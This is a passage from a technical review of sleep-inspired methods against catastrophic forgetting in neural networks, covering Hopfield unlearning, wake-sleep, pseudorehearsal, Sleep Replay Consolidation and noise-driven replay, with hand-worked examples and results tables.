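Here μᵢˢ is the value of unit i in pattern s. The weight between two units is positive if their values usually match across the patterns and negative if they usually differ. This is a form of Hebbian learning, in which connections strengthen between units that are active together.

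To recall a pattern, the network starts from some state and its units update one at a time. Each unit adds up its input, Σⱼ Tᵢⱼμⱼ, and takes the value +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. No update can raise the energy, E = −Σ Tᵢⱼμᵢμⱼ, so the network eventually settles into a state that further updates do not change. If the stored patterns are few and dissimilar, a network started from a damaged copy of one settles into the complete pattern.

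Storing memories also creates unintended stable states, called spurious states. As an analogy, Hopfield and colleagues described a network that has learned "Walter, white", "Walter, black" and "Harold, grey" but may also recall "Walter, grey".

Eight units are enough to work through an example by hand. Arrange them in four pairs and store the patterns A, B and C:

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 |
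|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | + + | + + | + + | + + |
| B | + + | + + | − − | − − |
| C | + + | − − | + + | − − |
| M (never stored) | + + | + + | + + | − − |

Two units in the same pair have equal values in all three patterns, so the weight between them is 3. The weight between units in different pairs is +1, except between pairs 1 and 4 and between pairs 2 and 3, where it is −1. In pattern A, a unit in pair 2 receives 3 from its partner, 2 from pair 1, −2 from pair 3 and 2 from pair 4. The total is 5, so the unit stays at +1. In M, which gives each unit its majority value across A, B and C, the same unit receives 3 + 2 − 2 − 2 = 1, so it again stays at +1. The other units also keep their values, so M is stable.

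Unlearning goes as follows:

1. Set all the units to random values.
2. Let the network settle into a stable state μᶠ.
3. Change every weight by −ε μᵢᶠ μⱼᶠ, where ε is small. This is the storage rule with its sign reversed.
4. Repeat.

If the network settles into M and ε is 0.2, each of the seven other units then contributes 0.2 less towards holding a unit at its value in M, so the input to a unit in pair 2 falls from 1 to −0.4. If that unit updates first, it switches to −1, its partner follows, and the network is in C. If a unit in pair 3 or pair 4 updates first, the network ends up in B or A. The stored patterns are weakened much less, because each matches M in only six of the eight units. In A, the input to a unit in pair 2 falls from 5 to 4.4.

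Hopfield and colleagues used a gentler ε of 0.01, which in this example would take fifteen visits to M. They stored five memories in 32 units. Before unlearning, about three times as many random starts ended in the easiest memory to reach as in the hardest. Afterwards the ratio was about 1.4, and fewer starts ended in spurious states. Random starts reach the strongest states most often, so unlearning weakens those the most. But the procedure does not distinguish real memories from false ones, and too much of it destroys both.

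The two *Nature* articles identified the false memories as the main problem. *Dreams, endocannabinoids and itinerant dynamics in neural networks* argues that in real brains the dangerous states are instead genuine memories imprinted too strongly. On that view, dreams would replay these obsessions to weaken them.

### How much more can a dreaming network store?

With the storage rule above, a network of N units can hold about 0.14N random patterns, or 14 in a network of 100 units. Beyond this limit, it loses both old and new patterns. In *Catastrophic Forgetting and the Pseudorehearsal Solution in Hopfield Networks*, McCallum (2007) found that only about nine patterns were still stable after a 100-unit network had learned 18. The theoretical maximum for networks with symmetric weights is N patterns, so the rule leaves most of that capacity unused.

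Unlearning recovers much of this storage capacity. In *Dreaming neural networks*, Fachechi, Agliari and Barra (2018) write that a variant by Plakhov and Semenov reaches the maximum. But subtraction alone has a drawback. In a closely related model, all the weights shrink towards zero as unlearning continues, and less and less random noise in the units' updates is enough to disrupt recall.

Fachechi and colleagues therefore combined removal with reinforcement. In sleep session k, their rule changes the whole weight matrix J, which is the storage rule's matrix divided by N:

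J(k+1) = J(k) + [ε / (1 + εk)] × [J(k) − J(k)²]

The J term strengthens patterns of activity and the J² term weakens them. Suppose J multiplies a pattern by a factor λ. The bracket then changes λ in proportion to λ − λ², so a factor between 0 and 1 grows, a factor above 1 shrinks, and a factor of 0 stays at 0. Every stored memory and every combination of them ends up with a factor of 1, so memories that were too strong or too weak become equally strong. Anything unrelated to them stays at 0.

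The capacity rises from 0.14N without sleep to about 0.4N after one unit of sleep time and 0.8N after five, and approaches N with further sleep. The rule needs both reinforcement and removal, because reinforcement alone makes recall more resistant to noise without raising capacity, while removal alone raises capacity but leaves recall fragile.

This kind of sleep needs only the weights, not stored examples, but each weight's change depends on weights elsewhere in the network, which is hard to imagine in a brain. The "daydreaming" rule in *Daydreaming Hopfield Networks and their surprising effectiveness on correlated data* (Serricchio et al., 2024) avoids that dependence by reinforcing one stored example each time it unlearns a state the network has settled into. Because it has to keep the examples, it is partly a form of rehearsal.

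Real synapses can't grow without limit. *Dreaming improves memorization in a Hopfield model with bounded synaptic strength* (2026) found that capping the weights is enough to prevent the collapse at high loads, and that dreaming then lets the network store about three times as many memories, though too much dreaming still erased everything.

Most of this theory concerns a network that learns a fixed set of patterns and then sleeps. In continual learning, the network learns new patterns after each sleep, and unlearning worked far less well in that setting, as McCallum's experiments below show.

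### The wake-sleep algorithm

The best-known use of the word "sleep" in neural networks is the wake-sleep algorithm, which Geoffrey Hinton, Peter Dayan, Brendan Frey and Radford Neal published in 1995. It trains a network without labelled examples and has little to do with forgetting. The network has several layers of units that switch on or off at random, with probabilities set by their inputs. Recognition connections run upwards from the data to the hidden layers, and generative connections run downwards and can produce data.

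- In the wake phase, the network receives a real example, and the recognition connections activate each layer in turn. The generative connections then learn to reproduce the activity of each layer from the layer above. The weight from unit k to unit j below it changes by ε sₖ(sⱼ − pⱼ), where s is a unit's actual state (1 or 0) and pⱼ is the probability with which the generative connections would have switched j on.
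- In the sleep phase, the input is off. The generative connections start at the top and produce an invented example, or "fantasy". The recognition connections then learn to work out which hidden activity produced it, with a change of ε sⱼ(sₖ − qₖ), where qₖ is the probability with which they would have switched k on.

Nobody knows the correct hidden activity for a real image. The sleep phase solves this problem by having the network generate its own images, called fantasies, from its hidden activity, so the correct activity for each fantasy is known.

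Hinton and colleagues designed the wake-sleep algorithm mainly to find compact descriptions of data, and *Does the Wake-Sleep Algorithm Produce Good Density Estimators?* also presents it as a way to fit a generative model. The training data did not arrive as a sequence of tasks. For handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues trained ten separate networks, one per digit, and each made 500 passes through its own 700 images.

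The sleep phase also would not protect old knowledge if the data changed, because it adjusts only the recognition connections. The generative connections learn only from the data that arrives in the wake phase, so new data would alter the generator, and later fantasies would resemble the new data. To prevent this, the network would have to train its generator on old fantasies as well, which is closer to generative replay.

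### Pseudorehearsal

Also in 1995, Anthony Robins proposed a direct remedy for forgetting that keeps no old examples. Before a network learns something new:

1. Feed it random inputs.
2. Record the output it gives for each. These pairs are called pseudoitems.
3. Train it on the pseudoitems mixed with the new examples.

The pseudoitems record the network's current behaviour, so training on them discourages changes to it. In the two-weight network from the first section, training on task A ended with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, so the random input (1, 2) gives an output of 1.5. If the network learns this pair along with task B, its weights become 0 and 0.75, and its output on task A is 0.75, compared with 0.5 after training on B alone. If it instead learns the random input (1, −1), whose output is 0, along with task B, its output on A falls to 0. Pseudorehearsal therefore depends on whether the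 random inputs capture the behaviour that matters, which is harder to ensure for photographs than for small patterns.

Robins suggested that the mammalian brain faced catastrophic forgetting as it evolved, and that consolidation during sleep does the same job as pseudorehearsal. This is nearly the reverse of Crick and Mitchison's proposal, since the sleeping brain would strengthen, rather than weaken, what its own random activity brings up.

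### Strengthening or weakening the same states

Robins and McCallum (1999), in *The consolidation of learning during sleep*, compared the two accounts and argued that any brain-like network will need a sleep-like mechanism to keep learning substantially new things. In a thesis, McCallum then ran both methods on Hopfield networks that kept receiving new patterns.

Unlearning helped at first. When one network of 100 units learned 22 patterns in sequence without it, all 2,000 random starts settled into spurious states. With a burst of unlearning after each pattern, 69% did. But McCallum found that unlearning was hardly better than weight decay, which multiplies every weight by 0.9 after each new pattern and retains about the seven most recent patterns. After more than about 50 patterns, unlearning was worse. Most random starts lead to the newest pattern, so unlearning mostly weakens what the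 network has just learned.

Van Hemmen used another schedule, which deliberately overloaded the network with 40 patterns before it slept. Between learning and sleep the network could recall nothing, a far more severe version of the stability gap. After sleep the latest 40 patterns were stable, but a cue had to match nearly 90% of a pattern to retrieve it, and only 132 of a million random starts reached any of the 40.

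Pseudorehearsal needed two changes to work in Hopfield networks. The first was a learning rule that corrects errors, because storing a pattern again under the Hebbian rule only makes it stronger. The second was a different way to generate pseudoitems. Recording one step of the network's response to random input made forgetting worse than doing nothing, because a Hopfield network's memories are the states it settles into. McCallum therefore let the network settle from random starts and trained it on the resulting states. Unlearning also lets the network settle from random starts, but then weakens the states it reaches.

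In the long run, this kept almost twice as many patterns as weight decay or the error-correcting rule alone. It also worked when McCallum removed every real memory from the pseudoitems, so the network rehearsed only spurious states.

The eight-unit example shows how this can work. M is a majority vote among A, B and C, so it contains information about all three. The same network has three other spurious states, including (+, +, −, +) and (+, −, +, +), where each sign stands for a pair. If an empty network stores M and these two, A, B and C all reappear as stable states because they are now the majority votes. McCallum found that this also holds for three patterns in larger networks.

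The comparison favours pseudorehearsal, but it is uneven because pseudorehearsal used a different learning rule and up to 500 passes over hundreds of pseudoitems for each new pattern, while unlearning made a brief set of small corrections. Pseudorehearsal also slowed forgetting more than it prevented it. A 64-unit network learned 44 letters, digits and similar characters, then 20 more, and kept only about five of the first set and about 15 of the second. McCallum later improved the method with a test that separates real memories from spurious ones by how energy is distributed across their units, and a 100-unit network could then hold about 30 patterns.

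Later researchers took from this work the ideas that a sleeping network can weaken what interferes and reactivate what it should keep. Synaptic downscaling is a less selective form of weakening, because it doesn't first use random activity to find what to weaken. Reactivation has been more influential, especially the possibility that noise alone could recover old learning from the weights.

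## Can noise and local learning rules bring back a forgotten task?

Noise and local learning rules can bring back part of a forgotten task. In several experiments, a network that had lost an earlier task regained some of its skill after a period in which it received only random input and adjusted its own connections. In spontaneous replay, noise drives a trained network, and the weights determine which patterns of activity appear. Pseudorehearsal also uses random input, but unlike spontaneous replay, it needs responses recorded before new learning starts. Researchers combine spontaneous replay with local learning rules, which change a connection based only on the activity of the two units it joins, whereas gradient descent needs an error computed at the network's output.

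Most of this work comes from overlapping teams, many of them working with Maxim Bazhenov at the University of California San Diego. They started with a detailed model of the brain and later reduced it to a procedure for ordinary neural networks.

### Two opposite memories in a model of the cortex

González, Sokolov and colleagues (2020), in *Can sleep protect memories from catastrophic forgetting?*, simulated a patch of cortex and part of the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. Each memory was a sequence in which five groups of ten neurons, A to E, learned to fire in order, 5 milliseconds apart. To test the memory, the researchers stimulated only the first group and measured how well the rest of the sequence followed.

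The connections between the cortical neurons changed through spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), a local rule that strengthens a connection when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens it when the order is reversed. The network learned the sequence A-B-C-D-E and then E-D-C-B-A in the same neurons. Learning each sequence weakens the connections that the other needs, so learning the second damaged the first. After 400 seconds of training on the reversed sequence, recall of the original was no better than before any training.

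In another run they stopped the second training after 300 seconds, while some of the first memory remained, and switched the model to slow-wave sleep with no input. Recall of both sequences was better after sleep than just before it. The sleeping network alternated between active periods, called Up states, and silence. During the Up states it replayed fragments of both sequences, such as the single step from A to B.

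In many pairs of neurons connected in both directions, replay strengthened one connection and weakened the other, until the number of working two-way pairs had dropped to about 15% of its level after training. Some pairs then supported the first sequence and others the second. Alternating the two sequences during waking training had a similar but smaller effect.

The model therefore separates the memories by storing them in different connections, whereas the mouse recordings described earlier suggested that memories are separated in time. In the model, both memories replayed in the same Up state, although the dominant memory tended to alternate from one Up state to the next.

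The timing of sleep mattered a great deal. González and colleagues conclude that sleep can repair a damaged memory but not one that new training has completely erased.

### Alternating lessons with sleep

Golden, Delanois and colleagues (2022) used a simpler network and a more demanding task in *Sleep prevents catastrophic forgetting in spiking neural networks*. The units of a spiking network send brief pulses, as neurons do. This network had three layers and steered a virtual agent around a 50-by-50 grid, of which it saw a 7-by-7 patch. The agent collected pairs of food particles. Task 1 rewarded horizontal pairs and punished pairs along one diagonal. Task 2 rewarded vertical pairs and punished pairs along the other diagonal. The score is the share of collected pairs that were rewarding, so an agent that moves at random scores about 0.5.

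All the networks learned task 1 first. The scores after further training were as follows:

| What followed task 1 | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Task 2 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Tasks 1 and 2 in alternation | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Task 2 alternating with sleep | 0.70 | 0.68 |

Sleep and training periods each lasted 100 movements of the agent. During sleep, the input layer was silent, random pulses stimulated the hidden layer, and the connections to the output layer changed by STDP without reward. The network retained task 1 without further training on it and did about as well as when it was trained on both tasks.

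The noise might have carried information about task 1, because the researchers set each hidden neuron's firing rate to its average during earlier training. They tested this with three controls. In the first, they trained a new network on task 1 and let it sleep with noise that matched the firing rates of a network trained on task 2. It learned task 1 but showed no skill at task 2. In the second, the same kind of noise did not improve performance on task 2 in a network that had already mastered task 1. In the third, they gave every hidden neuron the same average rate, and sleep protected the old task about as well as before. These controls are good evidence that sleep preserved information already stored in the weights.

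They also tried a simpler protection, freezing the connections that mattered most to task 1. Freezing 10% of them preserved task 1 but prevented the network from learning task 2, and freezing 1% had the opposite result. Freezing 5% gave modest scores on both tasks, well below those with sleep.

The two-weight network from the first section helps explain why sleep did better than freezing. Every pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 solves task A, and every pair with w₁ = 0 solves task B. These two lines cross at (0, 1). Training on B alone moves the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 0.5), which is on B's line but no longer on A's. Golden and colleagues describe the same geometry in their network, which has many more weights. Training on task 2 alone took the weights far from the settings that solve task 1. Alternating task 2 training with sleep kept the weights near those settings while they moved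 towards the region that solves both tasks.

The network had an advantage, however, because its hidden layer learned from all four particle patterns before either task, and the researchers then froze the connections into that layer. The network already had features for both tasks, and forgetting could occur only in the last set of connections. As in the cortical model, the repair also required some trace of task 1 to survive, and enough uninterrupted training on task 2 made the damage irreversible.

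### Sleep Replay Consolidation

Tadros, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Sleep-like unsupervised replay reduces catastrophic forgetting in artificial neural networks*, turned the idea into an algorithm for networks that learn by gradient descent. They call it Sleep Replay Consolidation (SRC). It works as follows:

1. Train the network on a task in the usual way.
2. Replace each unit's activation function with a threshold, so that the unit either fires (1) or stays silent (0). Rescale the weights of each layer, using the largest activation seen in that layer during training, so that enough units fire.
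3. Create a noisy input by switching each input element on or off at random. The chance that an element comes on depends on its average value over all the training so far, so a pixel that was usually bright comes on often.
4. Pass the noise through the network. Each unit adds what it receives to a running total, fires when the total exceeds its threshold, and then resets to zero.
5. Change every weight according to the two units it connects. If both fired, add a small amount. If the receiving unit fired and the sending unit did not, subtract a small amount. If the receiving unit was silent, leave the weight alone.
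6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 many times, then undo the rescaling, restore the original activation function and go on to the next task.

Sleep needs no examples or labels. It keeps only the average input from earlier tasks, which takes up the same space however many tasks there are. For handwritten digits, this average is a grey blur. Noise that was not based on the average still partly recovered the earlier tasks.

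The sleep algorithm needs suitable thresholds, scaling factors and step sizes. Tadros and colleagues chose them for the highest accuracy on the training set, using a genetic algorithm, which tries many settings, keeps the most successful and combines them into new candidates. A later study of recurrent networks, described below, scored each candidate by its average accuracy on held-out examples from all the tasks. Such searches use old examples to help choose the settings for sleep, even though the sleep phase itself never uses those examples. A system with no access to old data would need settings chosen in advance on some other problem.

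### Why weakening can restore a memory

Three inputs and two output units are enough to follow the rule by hand. Input a is on only in an old image, b only in a new image, and s in both. The output units are called Old and New, and the one that receives more input gives the network's answer. Suppose training on the old image and then on the new one has left these weights:

| | From a | From s | From b |
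|---|---|---|---|
| To Old | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| To New | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The old image switches on a and s. Old then receives 0.6 and New receives 0.7, so the network gives the wrong answer. It has forgotten the old image, even though the connection from a to Old is still strong.

Input s was on in both images, and a and b were each on in one, so during sleep the noise always switches on s and switches on a and b half the time each. Suppose both thresholds are 1 and, for simplicity, the units start from zero at every step. Old never receives more than 0.6, so it never fires and its weights don't change. New fires whenever b is on. Suppose also that a weight grows by 0.01 when both of the units it connects fire and shrinks by 0.06 when only the receiving unit fires.

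After New has fired ten times, and a was on for five of those, the weight from a to New has changed by 5 × 0.01 − 5 × 0.06 = −0.25. The weights from s and b have each risen by 0.1, to 0.8. The old image now gives New an input of −0.25 + 0.8 = 0.55 and Old an input of 0.6, so the network answers correctly. It still recognises the new image, which gives New an input of 1.6.

Here sleep has weakened the link through which part of the old image could activate the new answer, but it has not strengthened the old memory. The outcome depends on the step sizes, so the search for good settings matters. If both steps were 0.01, the weight from a would end where it began, the weight from s would still rise, and the old image would give New 0.8, making forgetting worse than before.

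Tadros and colleagues ran a larger version with four images of 10 by 10 pixels, which the network learned in two pairs. If the images shared fewer than 12 pixels, the network learned the second pair without losing the first. With more overlap, it classified everything as one of the newer images, so its accuracy was 50%. Sleep restored the first pair when the overlap was 12 to 16 pixels, and restored it completely at 14. As in the small example, the output units for the older images never fired during sleep. Sleep mainly turned the connections from pixels found only in the older images to the newer outputs negative, and left most other weights the same.

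Networks with hidden layers changed in more complicated ways. One network learned the digits 0 and 1 and then 2 and 3, with a sleep phase after each pair, and the second sleep phase brought its accuracy on all four digits to 90%. Before that phase, activity in the hidden layers was nearly as similar for two different digits as for two examples of the same digit. Afterwards, the similarity between different digits was close to zero. In the second hidden layer, the units that responded most to 0 and 1 received more input after sleep, and those for 2 and 3 received less. Sleep had therefore strengthened some routes for the older digits as well as weakening those for the newer ones.

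To check for replay, the researchers drove this network with completely random input. The units that responded most to the learned digits fired more than randomly chosen units, and those for the most recent digits fired the most. This resembles unlearning in Hopfield networks, where random starting states also led mostly to the newest memory, which unlearning then weakened.

### Results on standard image tests

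The main tests in the 2022 study used class-incremental learning with two classes per task and a sleep phase after each task. Fashion MNIST has the same format as MNIST but contains pictures of clothing. The last column covers a different test, in which a network learned all of MNIST and all of Fashion MNIST one after the other. The figures are average accuracies in per cent:

| Method | Split MNIST | Split Fashion MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 | Two datasets |
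|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | 19.5 | 19.7 | 19.0 | 47.2 |
| EWC (penalises weight changes) | 20.4 | 21.4 | 18.5 | 74.6 |
| OWM (restricts their direction) | 77.0 | 58.4 | 34.2 | 91.3 |
| SRC | 48.5 | 41.7 | 44.6 | 61.3 |
| Rehearsal, 0.75% of old data | 79.9 | 55.2 | 39.4 | 83.1 |
| Rehearsal and SRC | 86.5 | 67.8 | 58.2 | 83.2 |
| Joint training | 98.0 | 87.9 | 72.4 | 90.1 |

On split MNIST, sleep raised accuracy from 19.5% to 48.5%. That is impressive for a method that stores no examples, since EWC gained almost nothing, but OWM also stores no examples and reached 77.0%. Rehearsal with 0.75% of the old data, about 360 MNIST images by the final task, reached 79.9%. On CIFAR-10, sleep reached 44.6%, better than both OWM and rehearsal. Adding sleep to rehearsal raised accuracy by about 7 points on MNIST and 19 on CIFAR-10.

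Sleep did less well in the two-dataset test. It gained 14 points over sequential training, while EWC gained 27 and OWM did slightly better than joint training. Adding sleep to a network that already rehearsed old examples made no difference. The test used the same ten outputs for digits and for items of clothing, which makes it a form of domain-incremental learning. EWC often does much better in that setting than when classes arrive in groups. Sleep's advantage over weight penalties therefore seems specific to learning new classes, where the newest outputs tend to dominate the others.

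Sleep usually lowered accuracy on the newest task. The clearest case is CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species that the network learned in two halves. After sequential training, accuracy was 5.3% on the first half and 95.4% on the second. With sleep, it was 63.2% and 45.4%, so the average rose only from 50.4% to 54.3%. Someone who needs all 200 species may still prefer the more balanced result.

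The photograph tests also relied on earlier training. For CIFAR-10, the researchers first trained convolutional layers, which detect visual features, on another image dataset, Tiny ImageNet. For CUB-200, they used features from a network trained on ImageNet. The pretrained layers stayed frozen, and new learning and sleep took place in the fully connected layers above them. Tadros and colleagues leave open whether SRC would help convolutional layers.

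They also combined sleep with iCaRL, which stores selected examples and compares new images with them. The number of stored examples covers all earlier classes together, and the figures are accuracies on split MNIST in per cent:

| Stored examples | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 53.4 | 65.5 | 76.9 | 87.3 | 90.6 | 92.9 |
| iCaRL and SRC | 70.0 | 78.1 | 84.5 | 88.9 | 91.1 | 92.7 |

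With 100 stored examples, sleep raised accuracy from 65.5% to 78.1%, slightly more than storing another 100 examples would have. The benefit shrank as the number of stored examples increased, and disappeared at 2,000. On CIFAR-10, the gain was smaller, about 3 points with 100 examples, but about 1 point remained at 2,000.

Sleep also reduced the ordinary training that iCaRL needed. Averaged over all memory sizes, iCaRL with sleep outperformed iCaRL alone trained for ten passes through each MNIST task, while using nearly four fewer passes. The saving in total computation is smaller, because a sleep phase takes about as much computation as training on one more task.

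### From feedforward to recurrent networks

In these networks, signals travel in one direction from input to output. Kubo, Delanois and Bazhenov (2025), in *Toward Lifelong Learning in Equilibrium Propagation*, applied SRC to recurrent networks, which also have feedback connections. They used equilibrium propagation, a training method that relies on local changes even while the network is awake:

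- In the free phase, the network receives an image and its activity settles into a stable state.
- In the clamped phase, a weak signal nudges the output units towards the correct answer, and the activity shifts slightly.
- The weight from unit i to unit j then changes in proportion to ŝᵢ(ŝⱼ − šⱼ), where š is activity in the free phase and ŝ is activity in the clamped phase.

A connection thus changes only if nudging the output changes the activity of the unit it leads to. During sleep the researchers switched to threshold units, noise and the SRC rule, and let the feedback connections take part in the replay. Each dataset again consisted of five tasks with two classes each. Kuzushiji-MNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters, and the ImageNet test used ten of its classes. Average accuracies in per cent were:

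| Method | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | Kuzushiji-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | 24.8 | 21.2 | 19.9 | 33.6 | 58.2 |
| SRC | 64.7 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 81.3 | 77.7 |
| Rehearsal, 2% of old data | 31.2 | 30.7 | 22.6 | 43.5 | 67.1 |
| Rehearsal and SRC | 67.8 | 50.9 | 50.3 | 83.5 | 81.4 |
| Joint training | 96.6 | 87.5 | 95.0 | 91.9 | 89.7 |

The 81.3% on CIFAR-10 isn't comparable to the 44.6% that feedforward networks reached, because Kubo and colleagues took their input features from a network trained on CIFAR-10 itself, which had already learned to tell all ten classes apart. Their ImageNet features likewise came from a network trained on ImageNet. They report a notable drop in accuracy when they used raw images instead. Good features weren't enough on their own, though, since the same recurrent design reached only 41.1% with sleep when trained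 on the same features by ordinary gradient descent.

MNIST and Fashion MNIST give a fairer comparison because both studies used raw images for these datasets. The recurrent network scored higher than the feedforward network with sleep, at 64.7% against 48.5% on MNIST and 45.7% against 41.7% on Fashion MNIST. It still scored well below the feedforward network with OWM, which reached 77.0% and 58.4%.

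Kubo and colleagues also report that rehearsal needed at least 15% of the old MNIST data to match sleep alone, but their form of rehearsal was unusually weak. With 2% of the old data, close to 1,000 images by the last task, their network reached 31.2%. The feedforward network in the 2022 study reached 79.9% with fewer than half as many images, perhaps partly because its training gave old examples more weight in the loss and made more passes through each task.

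Sleep also lengthened training on the five tasks by about 75%, from about four minutes to seven.

### Why does noise produce learned patterns at all?

Random input can evoke patterns a network has learned, even though it contains none of them. In a feedforward network, this happens because training has made some routes through the network stronger than others, so any activity at the input, even noise, tends to reach the units at the end of the strong routes. A recurrent network can produce richer patterns because its activity feeds back on itself. *Sufficient Conditions for Offline Reactivation in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Krishna, Bredenberg and colleagues, 2024) derives mathematical conditions under which such a network will return to its waking states when driven only by noise.

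They consider a network that keeps track of something by adding up changes, as an animal might estimate its position from its own speed and direction. The network's activity r is slightly noisy, and small errors would accumulate if nothing corrected them. A network that does the task well must therefore do two things at each step. It must update its estimate from the input, and it must pull its activity back from wherever the noise has pushed it. Under their assumptions, the best correction over a short time Δt is

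σ² × (d/dr) log p(r) × Δt

where σ is the size of the noise and p(r) is how often activity r occurs while the network performs the task. The derivative of log p(r) points towards more common states, so the correction always pushes activity from unusual states towards familiar ones.

If the input stops, the update disappears, leaving only the correction and the noise. The noise keeps the activity moving, and the correction keeps it among familiar states. This is a form of Langevin sampling, a standard way to draw random samples from a probability distribution. If the variance of the noise doubles when the input stops, in the long run the resting network visits each state exactly as often as the working network did.

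Suppose a single unit's waking activity averages 3 with a variance of 4. The correction then pulls the activity towards 3 at a rate of σ²(3 − r)/4. Doubling the noise variance offline gives the activity the same average and variance as in waking. If the noise stays the same, the average is still 3 but the variance falls to 2, so the network still visits familiar states but with less variety.

The test used networks that received an animal's simulated movements and had to output its position through simulated place cells. With the input off, the networks' output positions were spread over the arena much as in waking, though less evenly. When the training paths kept to a ring, the offline positions also formed a ring. A network that tracked head direction showed the same match between waking and offline outputs.

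Networks trained without noise still drifted among familiar states when the input stopped and no noise was added, but each path covered less ground. When the researchers added noise, the output position jumped about erratically. Training with noise thus seems to make the replay stable.

The theory applies only if the network does its task almost perfectly and its input consists only of changes in the thing it tracks. It predicts which states recur, but not in what order. It has no learning rule for the offline period, so it cannot predict whether replay protects a memory. It also does not directly cover SRC, which runs mostly on feedforward classifiers.

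Noise-driven replay may do little for the tasks that need it most, because offline activity reflects the states that the current weights make likely. If learning a new task has changed the weights so that an old task's states are rare, noise will seldom produce them.

Casco-Rodriguez, Krishna and Baraniuk (2026), in *Second-Order Dynamics in Noisy RNNs Produce Exploration and Temporal Compression in Replay*, extended the theory to two features of biological replay that the first version leaves out. Animals replay a variety of routes, often faster than they originally ran them. The researchers modified trained networks in two ways:

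- Adaptation subtracts a running average of each unit's recent activity, so a unit that stays active gradually becomes harder to drive. This pushes the network out of states where it would otherwise linger.
- Momentum carries part of each change in activity over to the next step, so the network continues in the direction it was moving.

On simulated mazes, adaptation made the replayed paths visit more places but usually slowed them down. Momentum sped them up, and replay reached the end of a path up to 30% sooner than waking activity did. With both mechanisms, the paths were faster and visited more places. The speed-up is modest compared with some estimates of compression in animals, which range from almost none to about twentyfold.

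Adaptation is the more interesting of the two for continual learning, since it might stop replay from settling on the newest or strongest memory. Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues did not test this. Their networks learned one set of routes, and the weights did not change during replay.

### Is the forgotten task still in the weights?

Tadros and colleagues conclude that a network can fail completely at an old task while its weights still contain information about it, and that sleep can use this information to recover the task. Much of the evidence fits this conclusion, but weights can keep some information about a task without keeping enough to rebuild it. In the two-weight network, training on B leaves w₂ at 0.5, a value that comes entirely from learning A. But the network contains no information about whether its output on A was once 1 or 0.5, so no amount of noise could restore the right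 answer.

Some studies measured the traces directly. In the experiment with four overlapping images, the weights after the second task still partly aligned with those of a network that had learned only the first. Kubo and colleagues found that part of the old weight pattern survived new learning and that sleep made the weights more like the earlier ones. They computed how much each connection to the output contributed to recognising a digit, then compared these patterns at different stages using cosine similarity, which is 1 for patterns with the same proportions and 0 for unrelated ones. After the network learned 2 and 3, the pattern for the digit 0 had a similarity of 0.38 to the original, and sleep raised this to 0.62. For the digit 1, sleep raised the similarity from 0.76 to 0.89.

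The controls with spiking networks are stronger evidence that the recovered skill came from the weights, because sleep gave no skill at a task the network had never learned. However, those networks slept between short periods of new training, before the old task was lost. SRC usually starts after the old task has failed, and recovery then has a more ordinary explanation. A network that learns classes in groups tends to label everything as one of the newest classes. If its hidden layers still respond differently to the older classes, weakening the newest outputs will let it give the correct answers again, as in the example with three inputs. In that case, new learning had masked the old task more than erased it.

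The hidden-layer changes in the 2022 study suggest that masking is not the whole explanation, since input to the units for older digits also rose. A useful test would be to shrink the newest outputs directly, without noise or replay, and measure how much accuracy returns. The choice of settings also matters, because a search that uses old examples can find how far to weaken the newest classes, even though a few thresholds and step sizes can't store pictures of digits.

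SRC also has effects unrelated to recovering lost tasks. When Tadros and colleagues applied it to a network that had learned a single task poorly, accuracy could rise greatly without any new data, but a well-trained network gained nothing or got slightly worse. *Slumbering to Precision* (2026) uses the same algorithm to improve calibration, which is how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy. Some of the gain in continual learning may therefore come from generally improving weakly trained connections.

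If old tasks do survive in the weights, a network should be able to learn several tasks before it sleeps, as people do in a day. Bazhenov, Delanois and Krishnan tested this in *Not Just After One* (June 2026) by training networks on two, three, four or five tasks in a row, with two classes per task, and applying SRC only once, after the last task. They used a network with two hidden layers of 1,200 units each for MNIST and Fashion MNIST, and a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10. They repeated each experiment ten times.

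Before sleep, each new task caused almost complete forgetting of the earlier ones. The single sleep phase recovered a significant part of the lost accuracy, even after five tasks. On the two MNIST-style datasets, average accuracy fell gradually as more tasks came before sleep. On CIFAR-10, it dropped sharply between two and three tasks and then changed little. Most weights decreased during sleep and a few increased, which fits the earlier finding that sleep mainly suppresses misleading connections.

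Bazhenov and colleagues interpret the falling average as a gradual loss of information about old tasks. But the average would fall anyway, because the network has to tell more classes apart. A network that remembers only its latest task scores at most 50% after two tasks and 20% after five, however much information about the old tasks remains in its weights. Their results for individual tasks also complicate the idea of steady decay, since the earliest tasks sometimes recovered as well as later ones or better. These results suggest that overlap between tasks does more damage than the number of tasks learned since. Researchers could measure the remaining information more directly by freezing the hidden layers after each new task, training a fresh output layer on examples of all the classes, and testing how well it recognises the old ones.

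## What does a sleep phase add to replaying stored or generated examples?

Noise-driven replay can recover only what the weights still contain, so most artificial sleep phases instead replay stored examples of earlier tasks or examples from a learned generator. Ordinary rehearsal and generative replay already do this while the network learns, so it is less obvious what a separate sleep phase adds.

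Training the two-weight network on task A and then on task B leaves its weights at (0, 0.5). If it then sleeps and replays only task A, gradient descent raises both weights by the same amount, to (0.25, 0.75). This restores A, but the output on B is now 0.25 instead of 0. A sleep phase that replays A and B together takes the weights to (0, 1), just as mixing the tasks from the start does, but the network does badly on A until it has slept. In larger networks, sleep could still help if it makes better use of a limited number of updates, or if it trains on something that waking rehearsal leaves out.

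### Two early designs

FearNet, which Ronald Kemker and Christopher Kanan published in 2018, was an early deep-learning system with an explicit sleep phase. One network quickly stores recent examples, like the hippocampus in the theory of complementary learning systems. During sleep, a second network trains on those examples together with generated examples of older classes, and the system then empties the first network. A third network selects which of the other two should classify each input.

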